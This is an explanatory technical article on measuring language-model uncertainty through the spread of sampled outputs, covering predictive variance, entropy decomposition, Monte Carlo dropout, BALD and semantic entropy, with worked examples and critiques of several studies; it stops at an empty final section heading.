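# Using the variance of sampled outputs to detect unreliable language model answers

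## What the spread of a model's samples measures

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, trained to predict how passages of text continue. It produces text one small piece at a time and can answer questions, write code or summarise a document. It can also give a false answer as fluently as a true one, and asking it how sure it is helps little. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) shows a model that gave a figure for the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica and put its confidence at 100%, but the figure failed a fact check.

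One approach from uncertainty quantification, the study of how far to trust a prediction, is to run the model on the same question many times and measure how much the answers differ. If ten runs give six different dates for one battle, a reader has good reason to doubt the date from the first run. The method is meant to find answers that are likely to be wrong, but it measures only inconsistency, and a model can give the same wrong date in all ten runs. It therefore works only to the extent that the model is more often wrong on questions where its answers vary more.

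### Why the same question brings different answers

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network uses the question and the text produced so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a last step turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, called the next-token distribution. Nearly all the probability should go to "Paris" after "The capital of France is", but it will be spread over many names after "My favourite city is". A decoding procedure then picks one token, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the network, and this repeats until the answer is complete.

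Given the same weights and the same text, a language model computes the same probability distribution over the next token each time. Samples differ because most systems draw a token at random according to these probabilities. Each token drawn becomes part of the input to the next step, so one different word near the beginning can change the rest of the answer. Greedy decoding instead always takes the most probable token, so in principle it returns the same answer on every run.

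Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If three tokens have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, 0.5 makes them about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and 2 makes them about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. Near zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Many systems also exclude unlikely tokens before drawing. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) sampled from the Qwen3 models with the recommended settings, which were a temperature of 0.6 and a cutoff that kept at most the 20 most likely tokens.

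The amount of scatter depends partly on settings the operator chooses, such as temperature, so anyone comparing the spread of two models, or of one model on two days, has to hold those settings fixed. Lowering the temperature does not make an answer more trustworthy. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calls a low temperature or a fixed random seed a brittle way to remove variation, because it works only on the exact same model.

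### Mean, variance and entropy

Monte Carlo sampling means running a random process many times and estimating a quantity from the results. Suppose n runs on one question give a particular answer the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ. Two quantities summarise them:

Predictive mean: p̄ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Predictive variance: V = [(p₁ − p̄)² + (p₂ − p̄)² + … + (pₙ − p̄)²] / n

The mean is the overall probability of the answer, and the variance measures how much the runs differ on that probability. When a run returns only text, as it often does, it counts as 1 if it gave the answer and 0 if it did not, so the mean is the share of runs that gave the answer.

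These are estimates, and they are rough when the sample is small. If an answer's true share is 0.5, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.16 with ten runs and 0.05 with a hundred. Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question and found that this was enough for stable figures.

Variance needs a number to work on, and "Paris", "Rome" and "Berlin" are not numbers. One way round this is to compute a variance for each answer separately and add them up. The other is entropy, which works on the whole list of possible answers at once. If the possible answers have overall probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, then

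Entropy: H = −(q₁ log₂ q₁ + q₂ log₂ q₂ + …)

Entropy is 0 when one answer has all the probability, 1 bit when two answers have half each, and 2 bits when four answers have a quarter each.

### Variance within runs and between runs

Consider a question with a yes-or-no answer, and let five runs give "yes" the probabilities 0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5. The mean is 0.5. Two quite different things are uncertain here. Within a single run the outcome is still open unless the probability is 0 or 1, and the variance of a yes-or-no event with probability p is p(1 − p). The runs also disagree about what the probability is. The law of total variance adds the two up exactly:

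total variance = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) within the runs + variance of pᵢ between the runs

In the example, the five within-run variances are 0.09, 0.16, 0.16, 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.15. The squared distances from the mean are 0.16, 0.09, 0.09, 0.16 and 0, which average 0.10. The two averages add up to the total variance, 0.25.

| Probability of "yes" in five runs | Mean | Within runs | Between runs | Total |
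|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 in every run | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 in every run | 0.99 | about 0.01 | 0 | about 0.01 |

The total does not distinguish the top two rows. The runs in the top row give contradictory answers, while all five runs in the middle row give even odds.

Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, apply the field's two standard labels to the parts of this sum. The part within runs represents aleatoric uncertainty, which is inherent in the question, and the part between runs represents epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model does not know. Shorinwa and colleagues give an example of each. No model can predict tomorrow's temperature with certainty, however much data it has trained on, so that uncertainty is aleatoric. The seventh decimal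 place of the square root of 2 is 5, but GPT-4o mini answered 6. More training on the subject would correct this error, so the uncertainty is epistemic.

The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the examples suggest. A coin toss is a standard example of aleatoric uncertainty, yet someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict the result better than chance. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* to argue that the distinction is clear only within a chosen model of the situation.

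Entropy also splits into the average entropy within runs and a remainder between them. For the five contradictory runs, the total of 1 bit divides into about 0.68 within and 0.32 between. Variance and entropy can rank cases differently. Two runs at 0.4 and 0.6 have a between-run variance of 0.01, and so do two runs at 0.75 and 0.95, but the between-run entropy is about 0.03 bits for the first pair and 0.06 for the second. Sale and colleagues argue that this is a weakness of entropy, because shifting all the runs by the same amount should not change the measured disagreement between them.

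Suppose a fixed model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 every time, and five runs return only the words yes, no, yes, yes, no. If these answers are coded as ones and zeros, each run looks perfectly certain, so the formula assigns all of the variance to disagreement between runs, even though one unchanging distribution produced all five answers. Sampled answers from a single fixed model can therefore be used to estimate the total variance but not how it splits, since, as Sale and colleagues note, one predicted distribution cannot represent epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models (2025)*, a survey, classes variation across sampling runs as a mixture of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

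Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty takes two levels of sampling. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses several paraphrases of a question and samples answers to each. It treats variation between paraphrases as epistemic and variation within one paraphrase as aleatoric. The labels depend on what the experimenter chose to vary, so two papers that both report "epistemic uncertainty" may have measured different things.

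### Bias and variance

The bottom row of the table is the troublesome one because its five runs at 0.99 have almost no variance of any kind, whether "yes" is right or wrong.

Statisticians describe the problem by dividing error into bias and variance. Let y be 1 if "yes" is right and 0 if it is wrong, and score each run by the squared distance between its probability and y. Then

average squared error = (y − p̄)² + V

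The first term is the squared bias, the error that remains after averaging all the runs. The second is the predictive variance, the scatter of the runs around that average. The five contradictory runs have an average error of 0.35, of which 0.25 is squared bias and 0.10 is variance. Five runs at 0.99 have zero variance, so their error is all squared bias, which is 0.0001 if "yes" is right and 0.98 if it is wrong.

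The bias depends on the right answer, y, but the variance does not. Any score computed from the samples alone, whether variance, entropy or something else, will therefore be the same in two cases where the samples match but the right answers differ. Drawing more samples does not help. Hägele and colleagues drew 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini on each question of GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as theory predicts, but the bias did not change.

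Between-run variance also misses some epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that more knowledge could remove. A model that assigns a probability of 0.99 to a falsehood in every run lacks knowledge, yet its between-run variance is zero. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, demonstrate the effect on a toy problem with a known answer. They trained ten networks to fit a curve that wiggles sharply at one end, where the data had almost no noise. The networks systematically missed the wiggles, but they disagreed little there and attributed the error to noise in the data, so their ignorance was counted as aleatoric uncertainty. The experiment did not involve language models, but the argument does not require them because it rests on the decomposition of error. Jiménez and colleagues advise treating such estimates as lower bounds on epistemic uncertainty and checking for bias separately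 on data with known answers.

If a question has exactly one right answer, disagreement among the samples proves that some of them are wrong. For example, if the most common answer makes up 40% of the samples, at least 60% of the samples are wrong. Agreement by itself doesn't prove that an answer is right, because a model can give the same wrong answer in every sample. Sample variance can't detect this kind of mistake, which is called a self-consistent error.

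Agreement among samples is evidence of a right answer only if something links the two, and the most likely link is training. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled base models, which have learned only to predict text, at a temperature of 1. When the models were asked for short answers or single sentences, the share of samples that gave the most common answer roughly matched how often that answer was right. For example, on questions where 70% of the samples agreed, the shared answer was correct about 70% of the time. The researchers propose that a model that put 70% probability on answers that were right only 60% of the time could lower its training error by shifting some probability away from them, and that long training should already have made such an easy improvement. They prove parts of this explanation and conjecture the rest.

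They also found that the match broke down in models tuned with reinforcement learning to follow instructions, and in models that write out their reasoning before answering. Both practices are common in the systems people use. The link between scatter and error therefore needs to be tested for each model and task. Scatter can still flag doubtful answers as long as wrong answers scatter more than right ones, which can be true even when the percentages are off.

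Hägele and colleagues measured the share of total error that comes from variance, from 0 (all the error is consistent) to 1 (all of it is scatter). For Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, this share rose with the length of the model's reasoning. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models had a smaller share on easy questions and a roughly constant or larger one on the hardest. This evidence, which comes from 2025 models, suggests that disagreement between samples can detect the largest share of error on long, hard problems. On easy questions, the mistakes that larger models still make are more often ones they repeat across samples.

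### What can vary from run to run

Bias is whatever survives averaging, so its size depends on what the runs average over. Statistics textbooks usually imagine training the model again from scratch each time; Hägele and colleagues kept one trained model and varied the examples in its prompt and the random draws of its decoding. A designer of an uncertainty score can randomise four things:

- The weights: each run switches off or alters a random part of the network.
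- The decoding: the network and the question stay fixed, and only the draw of tokens changes.
- The wording of the question: each run receives a different paraphrase with the same meaning.
- The model itself: several different models answer the same question.

Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, divide the sources slightly differently. They count the next-token distribution as a separate source, although a method can measure that uncertainty from a single run, and they treat a group of models mainly as another way to vary the weights.

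The mistakes a variance score can catch depend on what varies between samples. If a model gives the same wrong date in every sample, the error is pure bias when only the decoding varies, but it shows up as variance when the samples also come from other models that give different dates.

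## Sampling the model's weights with Monte Carlo dropout

Monte Carlo dropout runs a model several times on the same text, switching off a different random part of the network each time, and treats the differences between the outputs as uncertainty. Each run gives its own probability for the same token, so the method can separate disagreement between runs from uncertainty within each run, which sampling answers from one fixed model cannot do. The method requires access to the model's weights and several runs where one would otherwise be enough.

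### The Bayesian argument for leaving dropout on

Dropout began as a way to train neural networks. A network consists of units, each of which computes a number and passes it on to others. At a dropout rate of 0.1, each unit has a 10% chance of outputting zero at each training step, and the software scales up the remaining outputs to keep the average the same. The pattern of zeroed units is called a mask. Because the mask keeps changing, the network cannot rely on any single unit, and it memorises fewer quirks of its training examples. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training.

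Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani made the case for leaving it on in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2016). Training produces one set of weights, although many other sets would fit the training data about as well. Bayesian statistics keeps them all and gives each a probability, according to how well it fits the data and how plausible it was beforehand. This distribution over weights is the posterior, and a prediction is an average over it:

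p(answer | question, data) = average of p(answer | question, w), with the weights w drawn from the posterior

If plausible sets of weights disagree about the answer, the training data have not settled it, and the uncertainty is epistemic.

Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a network with billions of weights, so Gal and Ghahramani replaced it with a simpler distribution, q. A sample from q is the trained network with a random set of units switched off, and the random choice of units is called a mask. They argued that ordinary dropout training, with a penalty on large weights, approximately minimises the mismatch between q and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that assigns probabilities to whole functions. On this account, training already fits q, so each mask drawn at test time gives a sample from an approximate posterior, and averaging the outputs over T masks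 gives a Monte Carlo estimate of the average above.

The argument applies only to a network trained with dropout, because that training fits q to the data. It also requires q to resemble the posterior closely enough for its spread to reflect uncertainty about the weights. That is less certain, since the operator chooses the dropout rate. More training data should narrow the posterior, but it does not change the share of units that dropout switches off.

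### From masks to a score

The runs of a language model need something in common before anyone can compare them. If every masked network writes its own answer, the texts soon diverge, and the tenth token of one has nothing to do with the tenth token of another. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, solve this by fixing the text first:

1. Generate an answer once with dropout off, and keep its tokens.
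2. Turn dropout on, feed the question and the fixed answer through the network, and record the next-token distribution at each position.
3. Repeat with a new mask until there are T passes.
4. At each position, measure how much the T distributions differ.
5. Combine the positions into one number.

The masked passes cost less than writing T new answers, because a network can process a text it already has in one go.

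For step 4, the simplest measure is the predictive variance of the probability that each pass gives to the token in the answer. This looks at a single token. The usual alternative takes in the whole distribution and goes by the name BALD, from Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement:

BALD = H(p̄) − [H(p₁) + H(p₂) + … + H(p_T)] / T

Each p is now the full next-token distribution from one pass, p̄ is the average of these distributions, and H is entropy. BALD is so the between-run part of the entropy, which was about 0.32 bits for the five contradictory runs in the earlier example. It is 1 bit if half the passes give one token a probability of 1 and the other half give a different token a probability of 1.

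BALD is also known as mutual information. An estimate of it from T passes cannot exceed log₂ T bits and tends to be too low when T is small.

### How averaging over tokens dilutes the signal

Most tokens in an answer carry little risk, so averaging the variance over all of them can hide uncertainty about the few that matter. Suppose that in a 50-token sentence about a battle, the year has a variance of 0.10 across the dropout masks and the other 49 tokens do not vary. The mean variance is 0.10/50, or 0.002. A sentence in which all 50 tokens vary harmlessly, with a variance of 0.002 each, has the same mean variance.

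Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-Free LLM Self-Evaluation*, used a formula that dilutes the signal further. In each of five passes, they took the probability of the most likely token at every position and averaged these over the answer. Calling the averages m₁ to m₅, the score is their variance:

score = [(m₁ − m̄)² + (m₂ − m̄)² + … + (m₅ − m̄)²] / 5

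This formula averages over tokens before squaring. A change in the doubtful year's probability changes each m by only a fiftieth as much, so the year's variance of 0.10 shrinks by a factor of 2,500, to 0.00004. Doubling the answer's length would shrink it by another factor of four, even though the year would be no more reliable. The formula also ignores which token is most probable. If one mask gives "1805" a probability of 0.9 and another gives "1815" a probability of 0.9, the formula treats the two passes as identical.

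Wang and colleagues tested this score on seven Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 72 billion weights. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a score indicating more uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Averaged over the models, the score's AUROC was 0.52 in mathematics, 0.50 in reasoning, 0.51 in general knowledge and 0.54 in reading comprehension. The average token entropy of one ordinary run had a higher AUROC in all four areas, at 0.66, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.59 respectively.

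These models date from 2024 or earlier. The result is stronger evidence against the formula than against dropout. The researchers used dropout as a baseline for a different method they were proposing, and they report the number of passes but not the dropout rate.

Scoring an answer by its largest token variance keeps the 0.10 intact, but that variance often reflects an arbitrary choice of wording. Adding up the variances penalises long answers. The cleanest option is to score only the tokens that state the answer, if a program can find them.

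### A 2026 test on arithmetic questions

Ma and colleagues at RBC Borealis tested BALD on arithmetic, where the answer is easy to find in the output. They used five open models with 3 to 8 billion weights and three sets of word problems: GSM8K, SVAMP and GSMHard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers. Each model wrote out its reasoning and ended with a number. They kept this text fixed, ran the masked passes and calculated BALD only for the tokens of the final number. They converted each token's value to a confidence of 1 − BALD, set negative results to zero and averaged the confidences over the answer tokens.

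Subtracting BALD from 1 to get a confidence score is a convention, since BALD can exceed 1 and its size depends on the unit. If half the passes are certain of one token and the other half are certain of another, BALD is 1 in bits but 0.69 with natural logarithms, so the confidence would be 0 or 0.31. Ma and colleagues also tried dividing BALD by a maximum based on the number of plausible tokens, but this added more settings to tune.

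The other scores came from averaging the original run's token probabilities, over either the whole text or the answer alone, and from asking the model whether its answer was true. The main metric was expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. On GSMHard, BALD had the lowest ECE for all five models. On the two easier datasets, whole-text probabilities had the lowest ECE in eight of the ten comparisons, and BALD had the lowest in one.

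The GSMHard results look impressive at first. In the table, "whole text" refers to the better of two ways of averaging token probabilities over the original run.

| Model on GSMHard | Accuracy | ECE, whole text | ECE, BALD | Brier score, BALD | Brier score, constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.350 | 0.320 | 0.152 | 0.252 | 0.228 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.258 | 0.597 | 0.078 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
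| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.320 | 0.556 | 0.102 | 0.239 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 0.810 | 0.128 | 0.028 | 0.148 | 0.154 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.701 | 0.256 | 0.188 | 0.248 | 0.210 |

BALD does less well in the last two columns. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Someone who ignored the questions and always stated the model's overall accuracy, p, would score p(1 − p). BALD did worse than this constant guess for four of the five models. With 400 test questions, most of the differences are within sampling error, so BALD probably did about as well as the constant guess. For Llama-3.2-3B, where the ECE was small, this is probably because BALD hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. An AUROC would show how well it separated them, but Ma and colleagues report only ECE,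 its worst-case version and the Brier score.

The choice of dropout rate helps explain the low ECE. For each pairing of model and data set, the researchers tried rates of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 on 100 labelled examples and kept one for the test on separate questions. In every case, the rate they kept had the lowest ECE on the 100 examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, increasing the rate from 0.10 to 0.15 raised the ECE from 0.16 to 0.51 on GSM8K but lowered it from 0.31 to 0.14 on GSMHard.

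Ma and colleagues suggest that harder questions may need stronger disturbance to expose the variation. A simpler explanation is that more dropout makes the passes disagree more, which lowers all the confidences. This worsens calibration when the model is right 82% of the time, as Llama-3.1-8B was on GSM8K, and improves it when the model is right 35% of the time. Choosing the dropout rate on labelled examples then amounts to matching average confidence to average accuracy. The single-run scores in the comparison were not tuned this way. When the researchers used a larger set of labelled examples to correct the plain answer-token probabilities, the corrected probabilities had a lower ECE than the uncorrected BALD score for four of the five models on GSMHard.

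The result for DeepSeek-R1-8B, the only model for which BALD performed best on an easier set, calls for further caution because the model was trained to use a different answer format from the one the test required. Ma and colleagues think this mismatch is the main reason for its low accuracy. Some answers marked wrong may therefore be correct answers that the marking program could not find.

The study's results on the number of passes are more encouraging. As that number grew, the average entropy within a pass stayed roughly level, while the entropy of the averaged distribution rose and settled after about five passes. *UAT-LITE* (Hossain, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) likewise found little gain beyond five passes with a related method for BERT-type classifiers, which are smaller language models that label text rather than write it.

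### What the fixed text hides

A token's distribution depends on all the text before it, sometimes more than it should. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2024) tested two Llama 2 models with dropout on 592 × 392, which equals 232,064. Finding the last digit requires only 2 × 2, yet 4 came up in only about 20% of the samples. Supplying the first five digits of the answer doubled the probability of the correct last digit in the smaller model and more than tripled it in the larger one, although the last digit does not depend on the other five.

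In Ma and colleagues' procedure, the earlier text is the model's own working. If the working contains the line "9 × 2 = 16", the model will probably give 16 as its final answer under almost any mask, and BALD will be low. They acknowledge that their score does not cover other lines of reasoning the model might have taken. A designer could also score the working, but would then have to deal with the dilution again.

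### Models that never trained with dropout

Gambardella and colleagues say that the method applies only to networks that were trained with dropout and whose weights are available. They found very few language models that meet both conditions, but they treat Llama 2 and Mistral as meeting them. Outsiders cannot use the method on closed models such as GPT-4, Gemini and Claude.

The Bayesian argument for Monte Carlo dropout does not apply to a model trained without dropout. Switching off units in such a model measures how easily damage to the network changes its output. Answers that change easily may well be wrong more often, but confirming this requires labelled data.

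Even when networks are normally trained with dropout, leaving it on when they answer can make them less accurate. In *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, Caiado and Hahsler (2026) tested 19 language models of at most 355 million weights. They trained each to judge statements true or false, then ran 100 masked passes on 200 test items. At a dropout rate of 0.1, ten of the models were less accurate than with dropout off. The worst, a version of RoBERTa specialised in answering questions, fell from 73.5% to 49.7%, no better than chance.

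Caiado and Hahsler describe the loss in accuracy as severe in all ten models, but only three lost ten percentage points or more. The figures are also averages over single masked passes, whereas Monte Carlo dropout normally averages the probabilities across passes before choosing an answer. Their finding that dropout hurts factual recall much more than reasoning is weakly supported, because accuracy on the reasoning items was about 50% with dropout off and had almost no room to fall. The experiment shows that a mask can badly damage a small model, but it did not test whether the spread across passes indicated wrong answers.

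Ma and colleagues avoid the loss of accuracy because they generate their answers with dropout off. Dropout can also improve a classifier's calibration. Hossain and colleagues found that averaging over passes with dropout on gave BERT-type models a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than a single pass with it off. Temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by one number fitted on labelled examples, lowered ECE more and needed only one pass.

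### Flat uncertainty where data are missing

An estimate of epistemic uncertainty should be larger where training data are missing. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) tested this in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, using problems simple enough to plot. They sampled 15, 50 or 150 noisy points from a wavy curve, leaving out the middle. To these points they fitted a small network with dropout and two standard Bayesian models, a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network.

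Both Bayesian models had narrow error bands near the data and wide ones in the gap, while the dropout band had about the same width everywhere. In a two-dimensional version, the dropout network's variance was again no higher in the region without data than elsewhere, even though its errors there were large. More noise in the data widened the dropout band by a similar amount across the whole range.

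If this carries over to language models, the method would fail to flag unreliable answers on subjects the training text barely covered, where it is most needed. The networks in the experiment had two small layers and fitted curves, so the result may well not apply to language models. Djupskås and colleagues want further experiments before anyone rejects the method. But they were testing its central claim, that dropout approximates a deep Gaussian process, and that claim should hold best for simple curves.

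Dropout uncertainty can even be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. *SECURE-AI* (Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) applied 20 dropout passes to a network that detects coughs in sound recordings, and found that the entropy of the averaged prediction was 0.45 for wrong predictions and 0.57 for right ones. Keeping only the half of the recordings with the least uncertainty cut accuracy from 78% to 60%. Many of the errors were other sounds, mostly speech, that the network classified as coughs under every dropout mask, so the passes agreed. A language model that has firmly learned a falsehood could fail in the same way.

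### Weight ensembles and single-pass substitutes

Dropout masks are all applied to the same trained network, so the resulting predictions share that network's errors. A weight ensemble trains several networks from different random starting points and compares their predictions. When Djupskås and colleagues combined dropout networks trained from different starting points, the error band widened in the data gap, as it should, because each network had filled the gap differently. The band's shape came even closer to that of the Bayesian models when they removed dropout altogether, so the useful variation in this experiment came from repeated training rather than from the masks.

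Almost no one can repeat the full training of a large language model. A LoRA ensemble takes less compute because it keeps one base model and trains only several small sets of additional weights for it. The members differ only in these added weights, so an error in the base model is likely to appear in all of them. Another method, which Tunyu Zhang and colleagues published in 2026, makes small random changes to the weights and adds up the resulting uncertainty over every token of a fixed response.

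In *FLUE*, Gao, Gong and colleagues try to imitate dropout in a single run. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and neighbouring layers in the upper part often hold very similar numbers. FLUE mixes the numbers from these layers in random proportions many times. Each mixture yields its own token distribution, so the method gets many samples from one run. Another model, which has to be trained, then turns the token uncertainties into a score for the whole answer.

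FLUE's AUROC, averaged over eight models, was between 0.77 and 0.81 on five question sets. Semantic entropy, which samples several full answers and groups them by meaning, scored between 0.75 and 0.87. FLUE scored two to five points higher than semantic entropy on the three sets of general questions, but ten points lower on arithmetic and six points lower on biomedicine. With Llama 3.1 8B, the newest model in the test, FLUE scored lower on all five sets.

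The method is less closely related to dropout than the name of its sampling step, MC-FLUE, suggests. Gao and colleagues prove that it agrees with dropout in the limit where the layers become alike and the mixing proportions stop varying. The samples no longer differ in that limit, so the proof offers little assurance about their spread. Because the last stage is learned, the AUROC figures also do not show how much of the performance comes from the random mixing.

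## Sampling answers and scoring their disagreement

The more common way to produce variation is to keep the network's weights fixed and ask the model the same question K times at a temperature above zero. A program then measures how much the K answers disagree. The simplest versions need only the text of the answers, so they work on closed models, unlike Monte Carlo dropout.

### Paraphrases look like disagreement

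A program that compares answers character by character treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that names the capital of France as "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over the three texts is 0.94 nats, the same as if the second answer were "Rome". (Most work on this method uses natural logarithms, which give entropy in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.) Merging the two Paris answers leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33 nats.

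Entropy calculated from whole-text probabilities also tends to be higher for long answers, whether or not the model is uncertain about the facts. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so longer texts tend to have lower probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a twenty-token answer has a probability of 0.12.

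Grouping the answers by meaning keeps paraphrases from counting as disagreement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) found in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that this grouping raised the average AUROC from 0.69 to 0.79 across 30 pairings of models and question sets.

### The semantic entropy algorithm

Semantic entropy is the entropy of the distribution over meanings:

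SE = −[P(c₁) ln P(c₁) + P(c₂) ln P(c₂) + …]

Here P(c) is the total probability of all the texts that express the meaning c. Nobody can list all those texts, so the method works from a sample:

1. Draw K answers to the question.
2. Start a group with the first answer. Compare each later answer with the first member of every existing group. If the two entail each other, the new answer joins that group, and if it matches no group it starts its own.
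3. Estimate the probability of each group.
4. Compute the entropy of these probabilities.

One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Step 2 checks both directions, because "in March 1912" entails "in 1912" but not the reverse. It also attaches the question to each answer, because the word "Paris" alone is not a statement. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a small language model trained to recognise entailment, and its labels matched their own hand labels about 93% of the time on one question set and 95% on another. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5, which they prompted to reply with "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral".

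Strict entailment can split answers that a reader would accept as the same. When Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some samples gave 1 October 1998 and one gave only 1998. The algorithm put them in separate groups and flagged the answer as doubtful. The order of the samples can also matter, because an entailment model may match A with B and B with C but not A with C. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) reports that the code from the 2024 study occasionally put two identical texts in different groups. Checking for identical texts first prevents this and reduces the number of calls to the entailment model.

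Step 3 has two versions. The simpler one, discrete semantic entropy, uses the share of the K answers in each group. It needs no token probabilities, and Farquhar and colleagues found it performed about as well as the version that uses them.

The other version adds up the probabilities of the sampled texts in each group. Suppose the samples contain four wordings: "Canberra" with a probability of 0.35, "It's Canberra" with 0.15, "Sydney" with 0.25 and "Melbourne" with 0.05. The groups sum to 0.50, 0.25 and 0.05. The missing 0.20 belongs to wordings that were not sampled, so the method divides each sum by 0.80. This gives 0.63, 0.31 and 0.06, with an entropy of 0.83 nats. In *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, Park and Cho call the summed probabilities a biased estimate and use counts instead.

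Many implementations also correct for length by replacing the product of the token probabilities with their geometric mean. Two wordings of one answer might then have values of 0.9 each, which sum to 1.8, so the division in the last step is necessary. Farquhar and colleagues concede that this correction has little theoretical justification, and Ciosek and colleagues found that neither the version with it nor the version without it was clearly better.

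Anyone reimplementing the method should use the entropy formula from the 2024 paper. The 2023 paper averages −ln P(c) over the groups with equal weight. For two groups with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, this gives 1.20 nats, but the entropy of two groups cannot exceed 0.69. The 2024 paper weights each group by its probability, which gives the correct value of 0.33.

### Ten answers about Australia

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times, and after grouping there are six answers for Canberra, three for Sydney and one for Melbourne. Three common scores are:

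- Agreement rate: 6/10 = 0.6
- Semantic entropy, from counts: −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90 nats
- Chance that two samples differ: 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54

The last of these is a variance. Write each answer as a list of zeros with a single 1 for the city it names, so that Canberra is (1, 0, 0), Sydney (0, 1, 0) and Melbourne (0, 0, 1). Each position is then a yes-or-no event with variance p(1 − p). The three variances are 0.24, 0.21 and 0.09, and they add up to 0.54. The match is exact for any set of shares, because the shares sum to 1:

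p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + … = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

Disagreement between sampled answers is therefore the total predictive variance, extended to answers that are not numbers.

The three scores do not always rank questions in the same order:

| How ten answers split | Agreement rate | Entropy (nats) | Chance that two differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
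| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 1.23 | 0.60 |

An even split between two answers is the most doubtful case by agreement rate, but it is less doubtful than the Australian example by both other scores. The agreement rate does not depend on how the minority answers are divided, while entropy rises quickly with the number of rare answers. Only the agreement rate looks like a confidence in a particular answer, although a rate of 0.6 may not mean a 60% chance of being right.

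Entropy and variance describe the whole set of samples, not any one answer. Farquhar and colleagues judged the correctness of a separate answer that they generated at a temperature of 0.1. If that answer were Sydney, the entropy would still be 0.90, even though only three of the ten samples match it.

### Allowing for partial agreement

A score can also compare one particular answer with all the samples. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, use a measure called dissimilarity:

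dissimilarity = average of [1 − s(answer, sample)] over the K samples

An entailment model scores the similarity s from 0 to 1. If s can only be 0 or 1, the dissimilarity is 0.4 for Canberra and 0.7 for Sydney. Intermediate values let the program treat "1998" and "1 October 1998" as a near match. Measures based on shared words need less computation but are cruder, since "The capital is Canberra" and "The capital is Sydney" share three of their four words.

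Other variants use the similarity between every pair of samples. Some treat the answers as points in a network, with stronger links between more similar ones, and measure how far the chosen answer lies from the centre. Kernel language entropy, which Alexander Nikitin and colleagues proposed in 2024, puts the similarities in a matrix, scales it so that its diagonal sums to 1 and takes the entropy of its eigenvalues. For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Unrelated answers give 0.69 nats, identical ones give 0, and a similarity of 0.8 gives 0.33. This avoids having to classify two answers as the same or different, but the score then depends on how the similarity model grades near matches.

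### Sampling error and the number of samples

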